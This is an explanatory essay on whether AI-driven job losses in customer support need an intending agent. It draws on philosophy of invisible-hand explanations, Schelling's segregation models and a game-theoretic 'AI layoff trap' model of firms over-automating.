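# How firms' separate decisions about AI add up to structural change, and whether that needs an intending agent

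## The question and the ideas it depends on

Economists use the phrase "structural change" for a lasting shift in how an economy gets its work done and in who earns the income from it. The textbook case is the movement of labour out of farming. Over several generations, tractors and better-paid jobs in towns drew people off the land, though hardly any farmer bought a tractor in order to change national employment. Artificial intelligence (AI) may bring a comparable shift to office and service work. Firms that build, sell or use AI each pursue their own advantage, and together they may displace human workers and decision-makers on a scale that none of them chose.

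Some writers explain structural change from AI as the sum of firms' separate decisions. Others describe it as something that capital or the market wants. Both descriptions can fit the same employment statistics, and much of the disagreement depends on what counts as intending something.

### A hotel chain and its suppliers

Suppose a hotel chain employs 1,000 people to answer guests' calls and messages. It installs an AI system that can change a booking or send a receipt, and over two years it lets the support staff shrink to 600. The system runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply. A software company sells the system, and a third company trained the model.

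Hyatt Hotels has a roughly similar arrangement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Thousands of customer service workers face the axe as AI takes over* (2026), Hyatt uses AI from a startup called Sierra for simple requests, and Pat Nestor, who runs Hyatt's AI operation, said cutting costs "is clearly a driver". Hyatt also dismissed 30 per cent of its in-house support staff for the Americas in 2025, but a spokesperson said this had nothing to do with AI. The invented chain is therefore safer to reason with, because the cause of its job losses is stipulated.

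An operator is a firm or public body that uses AI in its own work, as the hotel chain does. A vendor turns AI models into products and sells them to operators. A model builder trains the general models that vendors and operators rely on. One company can hold two of these roles. Microsoft sells customer-service automation and also uses a great deal of it. Anthropic trains the Claude models and has also used Fin, a support agent sold by the software company Intercom, to handle its own customers' queries. Intercom reported that Fin resolved 50.8 per cent of those queries after just over a month.

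The operator wants cheaper support that does not drive customers away, but operators' plans for their staff vary. The tax service 1-800Accountant expects to halve its spending on outsourced staff next year and use the savings to hire accountants. In People Matters' *Salesforce says fewer support roles needed as AI cuts workload, redeploys employees*, Salesforce denied that it was actively cutting support roles. It said it no longer needed to replace engineers who left and had moved hundreds of employees into other work.

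The vendor wants completed tasks, at least if it prices as Sierra does. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* describes a scheme in which a client pays when the agent resolves a conversation or talks a customer out of cancelling, and in most cases pays nothing when it fails. Sierra understands what this may do to staffing, since it points out that rivals who charge for each human "seat" in a contact centre undermine their own revenue as their AI improves. Salespeople at several technology companies also told Bloomberg, whose story the Los Angeles Times ran, that they routinely pitch such tools as a way to lower labour costs. But cutting the client's payroll is a means of making the sale. If clients kept all their staff and customers asked twice as many questions, Sierra could earn just as much.

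The model builder wants vendors to build on its model rather than a competitor's. Sierra's *Constellation of models* describes agents that combine more than 15 models, each chosen for particular jobs, so a builder has to compete for even part of one vendor's business. Anthropic's *Customer story* on Intercom advertises resolution rates of up to 86 per cent, and in an earlier version Anthropic said Intercom chose Claude for the quality of its answers and its reliability at scale. Customer support is one of the model's many uses.

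None of these parties needs to aim for fewer people to be employed in support everywhere. If anything, the hotel chain has a reason to prefer that its competitors keep paying for large support teams. Each party is doing local optimisation, which means choosing what is best for itself while taking the market and others' choices as given.

### What would count as displacement

Structural displacement is a lasting fall, across a whole sector or economy, in people's share of work, income or decisions. The hotel chain's 400 lost jobs are not structural displacement on their own, because other employers may have hired as many people.

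Jobs are the easiest thing to count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* gives 2,666,000 such jobs in the United States in 2025 and projects a fall of 141,800, or 5 per cent, by 2035 as automation takes over more tasks. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre headcount 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. But headcount in the Philippines nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to industry figures cited by the economist Torsten Slok and reported in Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. Slok attributes the growth to companies buying more support as it gets cheaper.

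If Slok is right, the number of people employed and the human share of the work can move in opposite directions. Suppose people handle 90 of every 100 customer contacts. AI then makes contact cheaper, and the total doubles to 200, of which people handle 120. Employment has risen by a third, while the human share of the work has fallen from 90 to 60 per cent.

Measuring tasks gets closer to the share of work, though the available figures are hard to compare. Rogelberg cites a Brookings Institution estimate that 86 per cent of a representative's tasks have high potential for automation, but this doesn't show how much AI does now. ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'* (2026) summarises a report by the vendor Cresta, which found that AI alone resolved only 9 per cent of support conversations, while 76 per cent involved both AI and people. Working out AI's share of the work in that 76 per cent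 would require knowing how much of each conversation the person handled.

The change can also be measured in wages. The median representative in the United States earned $44,770 a year in 2025. At that rate, the hotel chain's wage bill falls from about $44.8 million to $26.9 million. If it pays the vendor $8 million a year, people's share of its support spending falls from 100 to about 77 per cent. A sector could also keep its headcount and cut its pay. Workers who leave may lose income too. Revelio Labs tracked former call-centre workers in middle-income countries and found that half moved to other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

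Decisions are the hardest to count. Representatives handle returns and change customers' accounts, so they decide whether a guest gets a refund. Once the operator lets the AI system approve refunds, people no longer make that decision, even if nobody has lost a job, and the change would not appear in any of the figures above. One could measure this shift by recording the share of refunds that a person approved, or could in practice have reversed.

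### When someone intends an outcome

Curren (1987) gives a usable definition of intention in a footnote in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*. "Invisible-hand explanations" account for social patterns that nobody designed. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had required that the people involved neither foresee the overall pattern nor intend it, which Curren thought too strict. One trader might foresee that the price of beets will rise to a certain level but be unable to influence it. Another might try, without effect, to push the price to the level it later reaches. Neither has designed the price. Curren concluded that an invisible-hand explanation requires only that no one individual or collective has power, effort and foresight all together.

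Curren states the condition under which an explanation does not need a designer. Reversing that condition gives a definition of an intending agent as a person or organisation that foresees an outcome, tries to bring it about and has the power to do so.

Foresight without intention is common. Concentrix, a company that runs call centres for other firms, warned in its latest annual report that clients' tools had replaced some of its simpler services and might replace more. It foresees this loss but would much rather avoid it. Sam Altman, who heads the model builder OpenAI, said that customer support would be "totally gone". In *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, Sellers (2026) contrasts this forecast with the continuing growth of Philippine outsourcing. Taken only as a forecast, Altman's remark shows foresight at most.

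Power over one's own staff is not enough either. Apple considered replacing about 5,000 support jobs with AI and then put the plan on hold, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Considered Replacing 5,000 Support Staff With AI* (2026). Even if all those jobs were in the United States, they would make up less than 0.2 per cent of the country's customer service jobs. A founder who starts a company to rid the world of call centres and never finds a client has made plenty of effort but has no power.

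Foreseeing an outcome and having the power to prevent it don't amount to intending it, though together they can look more like intention than either does alone. Suppose a single model builder supplied every vendor, knew that support employment would halve as a result, and could prevent this by withholding its model, but sold the model anyway. If operators had kept all their staff and paid the same fees, the builder would still have achieved everything it was after. The fall in employment is therefore a side effect of its effort, not its aim.

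Cases with effort and power but no foresight are harder for the definition to handle. A marksman who expects to miss but hits the target surely meant to hit it. The natural fix is to say that an agent foresees an outcome if they see it as a real possibility, even if they have no confidence that it will happen.

Whether a firm meets the definition also depends on how one describes the outcome. Uber cut 10 per cent of its customer-service team in favour of AI (Moon, 2026, *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team*). Uber plausibly meets all three conditions for the outcome "fewer people in Uber's support team", but that doesn't mean it meets them for "fewer people in support everywhere". Curren's mention of collectives means that a group could also qualify, such as operators that agreed to empty their call centres together. A forecaster, a campaigner and a dominant firm do not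 qualify merely because they have foresight, effort and power between them.

### Two firms with the same choice

Suppose the hotel chain has a competitor. Chains A and B each earn a profit of $10 million, and each can keep its support staff or automate. Automating saves a chain $4 million in wages. But the dismissed workers were also hotel guests, so each chain's dismissals cost A and B $3 million each in lost bookings. These figures are invented, and they overstate how much the workers would spend on hotels. If only one chain automates, it saves $4 million, loses $3 million and ends with $11 million, while the other ends with $7 million. If both automate, each saves $4 million, loses $6 million and ends with $8 million.

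| | B keeps its staff | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its staff | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 7, B earns 11 |
| A automates | A earns 11, B earns 7 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on others rather than on the decision-maker. Here it is the 3 that each firm's dismissals cost the other. The table covers only profits, so it leaves out the workers' lost wages.

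A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. Automating is dominant for A because A earns 11 instead of 10 if B keeps its staff, and 8 instead of 7 if B automates. The same is true for B. An equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The only equilibrium in this table is for both chains to automate, although both would earn more if both kept their staff. An equilibrium does not require dominant strategies. For example, when all drivers keep to the left, no driver gains by switching sides, but keeping left is best for each driver only because the others do it.

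The result depends on the size of the externality. Write *s* for the saving and *d* for the loss that one chain's dismissals inflict on each chain. Automating is dominant when *s* is greater than *d*, and if both chains automate, both end up worse off when *s* is less than 2*d*. The bad outcome therefore occurs only when *s* is between *d* and 2*d*. With a loss of 1 instead of 3, both would still automate but each would finish with 12, so competition by itself does not make the firms poorer.

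Both managers may have studied the table and foreseen that they will end at 8. Neither is trying to get there, and neither can prevent it alone, because a chain that keeps its staff while the other automates only moves itself from 8 to 7.

### Cause, intention and responsibility

People who ask why support jobs are disappearing may want to know what caused the losses, who intended them, or who is responsible for them. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

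Whether AI caused a job cut depends on what would have happened without AI, and employers' statements are weak evidence of that. US employers cited AI in 121,401 announced job cuts through October 2026, according to International Business Times' *What Jobs Will AI Replace the Most in 2027?* The article also mentions a report by the job sites Indeed and Glassdoor that found little evidence of AI eliminating jobs on a large scale. An employer may blame AI because that sounds better to investors than weak sales, or may deny AI's role to protect its reputation. The decline that Revelio Labs measured coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but that timing does not rule out other causes.

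An intention is what a person or organisation was trying to do, and a change can have a cause without anyone having intended it. For example, a cheaper model can reduce employment in support jobs by changing which purchases are profitable for firms, whatever its builder intended.

A party can be responsible for harm it did not intend, as when a factory owner carelessly lets a chemical leak into a river. Someone can also intend harm without causing it, as when a saboteur's plan fails. On the definition above, the lone model builder that sold its product knowing employment would fall did not intend the fall, but there is an obvious case for holding it responsible. A legislature that could have changed the two hotel chains' payoffs may also bear some responsibility, though it dismissed nobody. How much each party bears depends on its duties and the alternatives open to it, which employment figures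 don't show.

Explanation by aggregation is one of two rival kinds of answer to how displacement could happen across a whole sector. It derives the overall pattern from many separate choices, none of them made in order to produce that pattern. Many invisible-hand explanations are of this kind. On this view, once we have described what operators, vendors and model builders wanted, what they knew and how their choices affected one another, there is no further aim to find.

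The other answer appeals to a quasi-agent, something people describe as having aims although it is not a person or organisation, as Karl Marx did with capital. On this view, capital or the market pursues displacement through firms, and their managers carry out that aim whether or not they share it.

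## Explaining a pattern that nobody designed

Explanation by aggregation goes back at least to the Scottish Enlightenment. Adam Ferguson wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767) that nations stumble upon institutions that people create by their actions but never design. Adam Smith's best-known use of the "invisible hand" metaphor came nine years later, in *The Wealth of Nations*, where he described people investing their capital as "led by an invisible hand". *Invisible Hands and the Success of Science* (Wray, 2000) summarises his argument that people who look for the most profitable use of their capital generally prefer domestic to foreign trade, and that this benefits their society even though they are thinking only of their own returns.

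Dayer-Tieffenbach (2011), in *Invisible-hand Explanations*, retells a fuller example from Smith's contemporary John Millar, who wanted to explain why slavery had largely disappeared from Western Europe by the late Middle Ages. At first owners had few slaves and kept them close enough to the house to supervise. New conquests then brought in more slaves, who had to live farther away. Without close supervision they worked less, and forcing them to work became more expensive. Owners eventually tried rewarding slaves in proportion to their work. In Millar's view, slavery ended once hiring cost less than coercion, without any owner having to object to slavery or want it to end.

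The nineteenth-century Austrian economist Carl Menger explained money in a similar way. Traders who couldn't find a direct swap accepted goods they expected to pass on easily. Others copied them, until nearly everyone accepted the same good as payment. As Dayer-Tieffenbach notes, Menger denied that an agreement or a law had created money. Friedrich Hayek later applied the idea to law and the market as a whole, and adapted Ferguson's words for the title of an essay, "The Results of Human Action But Not of Human Design". He believed this way of thinking had arrived late. The editorial *Social Order & Economics* quotes his remark that neither the Greeks nor their successors for two thousand years developed a systematic social theory.

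### Ullmann-Margalit's two kinds

The philosopher Robert Nozick coined the term "invisible-hand explanation" in 1974, when he argued that a minimal state could arise from people buying protection from private firms. In *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (1994), he contrasted it with a "hidden-hand explanation", which traces apparently unconnected events to somebody's design.

Ullmann-Margalit (1978), in *Invisible-hand explanations*, developed Nozick's expression into a category with two kinds of explanation. In the passages that Curren quotes, an aggregate explanation describes a mechanism that "aggregates the dispersed actions of individuals into the overall pattern". Smith, Millar and Menger all offered explanations of this kind. A functional-evolutionary explanation starts from existing customs and institutions and describes a process that preserves the ones best suited to their role. The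 Hopi rain ceremonies, for example, may have survived because they regularly bring a scattered group together. This is a form of explanation by selection, in which a practice spreads because those who have it survive or grow.

An aggregate explanation begins before the pattern exists, with individuals who have ordinary beliefs and goals and choose sensible means to reach those goals. It then follows successive stages until the pattern is complete. Ullmann-Margalit required the explanation to sound like the normal course of events, so it can't depend on a stroke of luck or genius. Curren adds that the label suits only patterns that people are tempted to think someone planned. Job losses in customer support can pass that test, because people naturally suspect a plan when many firms cut the same kind of job at about the same time.

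### Schelling's row of houses

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the best-known aggregate explanation in *Models of Segregation* (1969). In his model, 35 white people and 35 black people live in random order in a row of houses with no gaps. Each person's neighbourhood is the four houses on either side. People are content if at least four of these eight neighbours share their colour, which puts them in the local majority, counting themselves. Anyone with fewer like neighbours moves to the nearest point in the row where the condition holds and squeezes in between two residents.

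In Schelling's random row, 24 people start out discontented, 11 of one colour and 13 of the other. They take turns from left to right. Each move changes both the neighbourhood the mover leaves and the one they join, so some of the 24 no longer need to move when their turn comes, while eight other people become discontented. Once those eight have had their turn, everybody is content, and the row consists of six clusters of alternating colour, averaging about twelve people each.

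Thirty of the 70 residents now have no neighbour of the other colour within four houses. People wanted only to avoid being outnumbered, yet on average their own colour outnumbers the other by more than five to one.

The six large clusters come from the preference together with the random starting order and the rule for moving. The preference alone would also allow other arrangements. If the two colours alternated strictly along the row, each person away from the ends would share a colour with two of the four neighbours on each side, and would stay put. Clusters of five would also satisfy everyone.

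Schelling showed that mild preferences about neighbours can be enough to produce segregation. People who would happily live in a mixed street can sort themselves into separate ones, so an observer who sees only the result cannot conclude that the residents dislike each other. In a summary published by RAND, the American research organisation, Schelling wrote that one purpose of his models was to clarify how far individual preferences can be inferred from collective segregation.

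A second model in the same paper makes the inference even harder. In this model, 100 white and 100 black people would like to live in one district, provided the other colour does not outnumber their own by too much. The most tolerant white person accepts two black residents for every white one, the median accepts one, and the least tolerant accepts none. If the *w* most tolerant whites live there, they will all accept up to 2*w*(1 − *w*/100) black residents, which is 48 for *w* = 40 and 50 for *w* = 50. Black people's tolerance follows the same formula.

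Forty of each colour could therefore live together contentedly. But at that ratio ten more of each would also be willing to move in, and at 50 and 50 the least tolerant residents are at their limit. If one black resident then leaves for an unrelated reason, the ratio becomes slightly too white for the least tolerant black resident who remains. That person leaves, more whites arrive, and the process continues until the district is entirely white.

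Now suppose the least tolerant 60 of each colour refuse to live with anyone of the other colour. The mixture of 40 and 40 becomes stable, because the people who would have upset it no longer want to move in. In this case, making some people less tolerant keeps the district mixed.

Neither model proves that real segregation arose this way. Schelling called the row too abstract to be a "motion picture" of people choosing houses, and said at the outset that some segregation is organised and some has economic causes. The web page *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America began. In American cities, deeds barred black buyers, and lenders refused mortgages in black districts. A historian who left these out because Schelling's model produces segregation without them would mistake a sufficient cause for the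 actual one.

### How a pattern arose and why it lasts

Ullmann-Margalit thought that aggregate explanations could show not only how a pattern arose but also why it reinforces itself and lasts. Curren objects that a history of how something arose cannot in general explain why it lasts, and he assigns the two questions to different forms of explanation.

He calls the history a genetic explanation, following the philosopher Carl Hempel. If S stands for what follows from the stage before and D for further facts that the explainer simply adds, its form is

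S₁ → S₂ + D₂ → S₃ + D₃ → … → Sₙ.

In Millar's account, the conquests are a D because having a few slaves working near the house doesn't lead to war. Once war has brought more slaves, the problem of supervising them follows. Schelling's row needs no D, since each round of moves follows from the one before.

To explain why a pattern lasts, Curren divides the participants into groups by what they do and shows what each group passes on to the others. The explanation must also identify the incentives that keep enough people in each role. His example is banking, which began with goldsmiths who stored other people's gold for a fee. They noticed that customers rarely withdrew everything at once and began to lend out most of the gold. To explain why banks still create money today, we need to know why people now save, borrow and run banks, which we can't learn from this history.

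Schelling's row is unusual because the same motive explains both why the pattern forms and why it lasts. People move until they are content, and then they have no reason to move again. What ended slavery, however, may not be what kept it from returning. If owners stopped keeping slaves because supervision was expensive, cheaper supervision might have brought slavery back, unless something else by then prevented it.

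Curren's other correction was to allow participants some foresight. One of Millar's slave owners could have predicted the end of slavery and kept paying wages for his own reasons, and this would not weaken Millar's explanation.

### A checklist for explanation by aggregation

Together, Schelling's example and Curren's corrections suggest four requirements for anyone who offers an explanation by aggregation.

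1. Name the actors, meaning the people or organisations whose choices add up to the pattern.
2. State what each of them wants and believes, and give evidence for it.
3. Give the rule by which choices at one stage change the situation, and so the choices, at the next.
4. Derive the pattern from the first three, instead of describing it a second time.

The second requirement is easy to neglect. The philosopher David Hull explained the success of science partly by scientists' desire for credit. He held that the credit they value most is having others use their work, and that to earn it they must build on one another's findings, which produces reliable knowledge. According to Wray, Hull took the frequent disputes over who discovered something first as evidence that scientists do not act chiefly for the good of science. Wray replies with figures from the sociologist Robert Merton, who studied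 264 discoveries made by more than one scientist. Of those made before 1700, 92 per cent led to a dispute, compared with only 33 per cent of those made in the first half of the twentieth century. Often the discoverers took no part in the dispute, and others argued on their behalf. Hull may still be right about what drives scientists, but these disputes are weak evidence for his view.

Hull also held that it must be possible for individual goals to differ from the overall result. If every scientist cared only about the growth of knowledge, its growth would be no mystery. Similarly, if every operator cut its own support staff because it wanted fewer people working in support everywhere, nobody would need an invisible hand to explain the job losses.

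Curren departs furthest from Ullmann-Margalit in his third requirement. She accepted stages that follow one another in a way that sounds normal. He wants the explainer to state the principles that drive each step, such as that people who desire something will normally also desire what they believe to be the best means of getting it. The explainer must also trace how actions change the situation that everyone faces next, because motives explain what people set out to do, and people often bring about something more or something else. Hull (1997), in *What's Wrong with Invisible-Hand Explanations?*, likewise regarded the character of the mechanisms as the most important issue.

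### The checklist applied to customer support

"AI chatbots spread, and then call-centre employment fell" fails the checklist because it gives only the first and last stages. "The market is pushing people out of support work" fails the first requirement unless the speaker can replace "the market" with particular buyers and sellers.

An invented example can meet all four requirements, except that it has to stipulate the motives instead of giving evidence for them. Suppose five hotel chains, A to E, each employ 1,000 support workers. A vendor offers an AI system for $3.00 per resolved contact. Each chain wants cheaper support but worries about annoying its guests, and the more it worries, the less it will pay. Chain A will pay up to $3.00, B up to $2.80, C up to $2.60, D up to $2.40 and E up to $2.20. The vendor wants more clients, and each new one helps cover its fixed costs, so it lowers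 the price for everyone by 20 cents whenever a chain signs up. A chain that buys the system lets its support staff shrink from 1,000 to 600, while the number of guests' questions stays the same.

| Price per resolved contact | Chain that buys | Support workers left in all five chains |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | A | 4,600 |
| $2.80 | B | 4,200 |
| $2.60 | C | 3,800 |
| $2.40 | D | 3,400 |
| $2.20 | E | 3,000 |

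The five chains lose 2,000 of their 5,000 support jobs, though each manager considered only their own budget and guests. If B were willing to pay ten cents less, only $2.70, it would refuse the system at $2.80, and so would the more cautious chains. The process would stop after A, with 400 jobs lost instead of 2,000. Knowing only that hotels like to save money is therefore not enough to predict which result will occur.

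Next, suppose the process has stopped there and a model builder cuts its prices, which lets the vendor charge 10 cents less. This price cut is a D in Hempel's scheme, since nothing in the hotels' behaviour led to it. Chain B now buys at $2.70. The price then falls to $2.50, chain C buys, and chains D and E follow. The same 10-cent cut would have eliminated no jobs if all five chains had already bought the system.

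The table explains at most how the jobs were lost. Structural displacement is lasting by definition, so we also need to explain why the jobs do not come back. Suppose the vendor raises its price back to $3.00 after all five chains have signed. Under the buying rule, B, C, D and E should go back to larger human teams. But they would have to recruit and train people again, and if that costs the equivalent of $1 per contact, even E will stay with the AI system until the price passes $3.20. The job losses caused by the falling price therefore last because of the cost of reversing them. A government that wanted the jobs back would have to address that cost, perhaps by paying for training, because returning the price to $3.00 would not bring any of them back.

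This result still covers only five firms in one industry. To extend the table to a whole economy, the explainer would have to expand the rule to include hiring elsewhere and any growth in guests' questions, then derive the total again.

### Whether a plausible story is evidence

The hotel example is easy to believe, which is a reason to be careful with it. A skilled writer could write an equally believable story in which operators cut support staff because interest rates rose or sales were weak.

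Ullmann-Margalit accepted that a well-formed aggregate explanation can be false, but she thought even a false one helps us understand how a pattern could sustain itself and offers a rational reconstruction of the concept behind it. Curren says in a footnote that these claims are easily shown to be mistaken, but gives no argument, citing lack of space. Schelling's row seems to support Ullmann-Margalit's view at least in part. It may be a false account of how segregation actually arose, but it still shows that strong segregation doesn't require strong dislike.

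Dayer-Tieffenbach reports another defence, that an invisible-hand explanation may miss the actual cause of an outcome and still identify a "virtual" cause, which would have produced the same outcome without the actual one. The explanation then shows why the outcome is resilient. Suppose the hotel managers automated only because a consultant made it fashionable. If the savings were real, they might have automated a little later anyway, in which case persuading them to ignore the consultant would only have delayed most of the job losses. But this argument doesn't explain why the jobs disappeared when they did, and it still needs evidence that the savings would have been enough to make the managers automate.

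A false story can show that something is possible, and sometimes that it is hard to avoid. Anyone who claims that it happened needs evidence for the particular steps and against rival accounts. Millar tried to rebut the obvious rival to his account, that the Church had abolished slavery, by citing Church laws that made it harder to free slaves. One forbade clergy to free a slave without providing two others of equal value. For customer support, the equivalent evidence would be records of when each operator bought its system, at what price, and whether its staff numbers had already begun to fall.

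### Whether the invisible hand must be benign

The public gains in Smith's example, and many readers have since taken "invisible hand" to mean that private choices work out for the best. That reading has made people suspicious of invisible-hand explanations, including Hull's. David Warsh recounts in his newsletter *Economic Principals* that a reviewer attacked Hull's account of science for its "optimistic fantasies". Hull said he had known that such explanations had a tarnished reputation in the social sciences, but had not realized how tarnished it was.

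This form of explanation can account for bad results as well as good ones. Nozick called the notion "descriptive, not normative" and pointed out that some patterns that can arise without design would be better if they were designed. Schelling mentions depressions and inflation, which reflect no general wish for lower incomes or higher prices. In a worse example from Curren, frightened people buy guns and hide them badly, burglars steal the guns, and criminals can then use weapons that police cannot trace to them. The violence that follows frightens more people into buying guns.

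Ullmann-Margalit (1997) argues in *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason* that conservatives can use the phrase "invisible hand" as an argument against liberals and social planners because they fail to distinguish the aggregate model from the evolutionary one. In the evolutionary model, an institution has survived because it serves a function better than its rivals did, which is some reason to hesitate before abolishing it. In the aggregate model, the institution is only the sum of many private choices, so its existence is not evidence for or against its value. A defender of automated support who argues that it must be efficient because nobody imposed it is relying on the evolutionary model without showing that any selection took place.

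The same paper compares the invisible hand with G. W. F. Hegel's "cunning of reason", the idea that reason achieves its own ends in history through people who are pursuing theirs. Unlike Hegel's idea, an aggregate explanation involves no aim beyond those of the individuals, so it cannot by itself support the claim that capital or the market is pursuing a goal.

### Who set the rules

Someone who watches only the hotel managers may overlook the people who decided what would pay, and Wray makes the same complaint about Hull's account of science. The Royal Society, founded in seventeenth-century London, admitted men of different religions, countries and professions so that their biases would be easier to detect. It performed experiments before an audience because its members knew that inventors deceive themselves. Journals later began printing the date they received each manuscript, which protected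 claims to priority and encouraged scientists to publish. A scientist who wants credit and ends up adding to knowledge is therefore acting within rules that other scientists wrote to advance knowledge.

Wray still credits the invisible hand with some of the division of labour in science, but he attributes the rest of science's success to scientists' own wish for knowledge and to deliberate design. Hull accepted that scientists had partly designed their institutions. The two disagree about how much of the result that design explains.

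The remedy is to include the rule-setters as actors with their own motives, as Curren does in his gun example. Legislation could easily break the cycle, so a full explanation may have to include the legislators who do nothing and the industry that lobbies them. In his view, such additions supplement an account of the participants' motives but never replace it.

In the hotel example, the vendor set one of the rules when it decided to cut its price by 20 cents for each new client. Suppose it chose that figure because it had worked out that each sale would then bring in the next. Then the vendor would have planned the system's spread through all five chains, and that spread would need a hidden-hand explanation. Nozick describes such cases as patterns "invisible to those within the institution but not to its designers". The job losses could still be a side effect of the plan, as they were for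 the lone model builder.

The vendor might also discover the effect of its discount only after all five chains had signed. If it then lobbied against a law requiring hotels to offer guests a human agent, it would be working to preserve an arrangement that nobody had planned. Nozick suggests that a ruling class could have a similar history. Wealthy families send their children to the same schools and hire people they get along with, without intending to form a class, and later the members of that class deliberately maintain it.

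## A model in which rational automation leaves every firm worse off

The two hotel chains in the opening section both automated, and both ended up poorer than if they had kept their staff. In March 2026, Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University published a general version of that problem in *The AI Layoff Trap*, which HCAMag's *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?* describes as a working paper. In their model, any number of firms each choose how much of their work to automate, and the two researchers then ask which policies would help.

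### What goes into the model

One sector contains *N* identical firms. Each starts with the same number of positions, and every worker earns a wage *w*. AI can do the work of one position for *c*, so replacing a worker saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Each firm chooses a share α of its positions to automate, from 0 to 1. The average share across all firms is ᾱ.

Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's own products. A worker who loses a position recovers a fraction η of the old wage, for instance through a new job or unemployment benefits. The worker is then (1 − η)*w* poorer, and the sector loses sales of

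ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*.

Everyone else spends a fixed amount regardless of automation. The firms share the sector's total sales equally because they charge the same price and AI produces as much as the worker it replaces.

Automation also gets harder as a firm does more of it. A hotel chain, for example, would automate requests to resend a receipt before it automated disputed bills. Falk and Tsoukalas represent this with an integration cost of *k*α²/2 per position, so each further step costs more, and a larger *k* makes the cost rise faster.

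### Why each firm counts only part of the loss

Suppose one firm replaces one more worker. It keeps the whole saving, *s*. The sector loses ℓ in sales, but this firm makes only 1/*N* of the sector's sales, so it loses ℓ/*N* and its rivals lose the rest.

Compared with a world without automation, the firm's profit per position changes by

*s*α − ℓᾱ − *k*α²/2.

The firm's own choice makes up 1/*N* of the average ᾱ. If it raises α slightly, it therefore gains *s*, loses ℓ/*N* and pays *k*α more for integration. Profit is highest when these cancel out:

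*s* − ℓ/*N* − *k*α = 0, so α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*.

If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the firm automates nothing or everything, respectively. Rivals' choices affect the firm's profit, but they don't appear in this condition, so the same α is best whatever the rivals do. Choosing it is a dominant strategy, and in equilibrium every firm does so.

Now suppose a single owner controlled all *N* firms and set one rate for them. That owner would bear the whole of ℓ and would choose

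α = (*s* − ℓ)/*k*.

This is the cooperative optimum, the common level of automation that would maximize the firms' combined profit. The equilibrium exceeds it by ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, where the numerator is the part of the lost sales that falls on rivals.

### Seven firms

Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with seven firms. The wage is 1, AI costs 0.3, and *k* = 1. Workers spend half their income in the sector, and those who lose their positions recover 30 per cent of their wages. Then *s* = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and ℓ = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, of which each firm bears 0.05. Each firm automates 0.7 − 0.05, or 65 per cent, of its positions. The best rate for the firms jointly is 0.7 − 0.35, or 35 per cent.

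At 35 per cent automation, owners gain about 0.061 per position compared with no automation, and workers' income falls to 75.5 per cent of its starting level. At 65 per cent, the owners' gain is 0.016 and workers' income falls to 54.5 per cent of its starting level. Owners are still slightly better off than without AI, so "worse off" here means worse off than with restraint.

Restraint doesn't hold because each firm gains by abandoning it. If all seven firms are at 35 per cent and one moves to 65, that firm gains 0.045 per position and each of its six rivals loses 0.015. Every other firm can make the same move for the same gain. Once all seven have moved, each has gained 0.045 from its own decision and lost 0.09 from the other six firms' decisions, a net loss of 0.045.

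Changing only the number of firms gives the following results.

| Firms in the sector | Share automated | Owners' gain per position | Workers' income, per cent of start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.061 | 75.5 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 0.046 | 63.3 |
| 7 | 65% | 0.016 | 54.5 |
| 100 | 69.7% | 0.001 | 51.2 |

A monopolist avoids the trap because it has no rivals to bear the loss. Adding a second firm moves the figure halfway from 35 per cent to the limit of 70, so the problem can arise without hundreds of competitors. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that people worried about over-automation should look at fragmented industries before dominant technology companies. A monopolist might still raise its prices, but their model doesn't cover that harm.

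The cooperative optimum counts only profits, so it is a cautious benchmark. Falk and Tsoukalas also consider a planner who values workers' income as well as profits. If the planner gave workers' income a weight of 0.3 and profits 0.7, the best automation rate for the seven firms would be 5 per cent. If the weight on workers' income rose to one third, the best rate would be zero.

### Ten firms and no cost of integration

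If integration costs nothing, a firm automates either everything or nothing. Suppose ten firms each pay a wage of 1 per position, AI costs 0.7, workers spend half their income in the sector, and laid-off workers recover none of their lost income. Each replacement saves 0.3 but destroys 0.5 in sales, so the firms as a group would do best with no automation. But the firm that replaces the worker bears only a tenth of the lost sales, or 0.05. The table gives the change in one firm's profit per position.

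| | The other nine keep their staff | The other nine automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its staff | 0 | −0.45 |
| This firm automates | +0.25 | −0.20 |

Automating adds 0.25 in either column, so all ten firms automate and each loses 0.20 per position. If every firm began with 100 positions, the ten together would save 300 in costs and lose 500 in sales. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma.

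The two hotel chains faced the same dilemma. Firms face it when the saving lies between ℓ/*N* and ℓ, so competition widens the range. If ℓ = 0.5, the range is 0.25 to 0.5 with two firms and 0.05 to 0.5 with ten.

### Foreseen, unwanted and still chosen

All ten managers, like the two hotel managers, can foresee the result and want to avoid it, but each still does better by automating. The outcome therefore has no intending agent, on the definition taken from Curren. Together, the firms act as if they were maximising total savings minus a tenth of the lost sales, though no firm cares about that quantity.

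The model also meets the requirements for an explanation by aggregation more easily than the example of the five hotel chains in the previous section. One reluctant chain could stop the process there, but here each firm automates the same amount whether it decides first or last. The motives are again stipulated, though, so anyone who applies the model to a real industry has to show that managers there compare savings with lost sales in this way.

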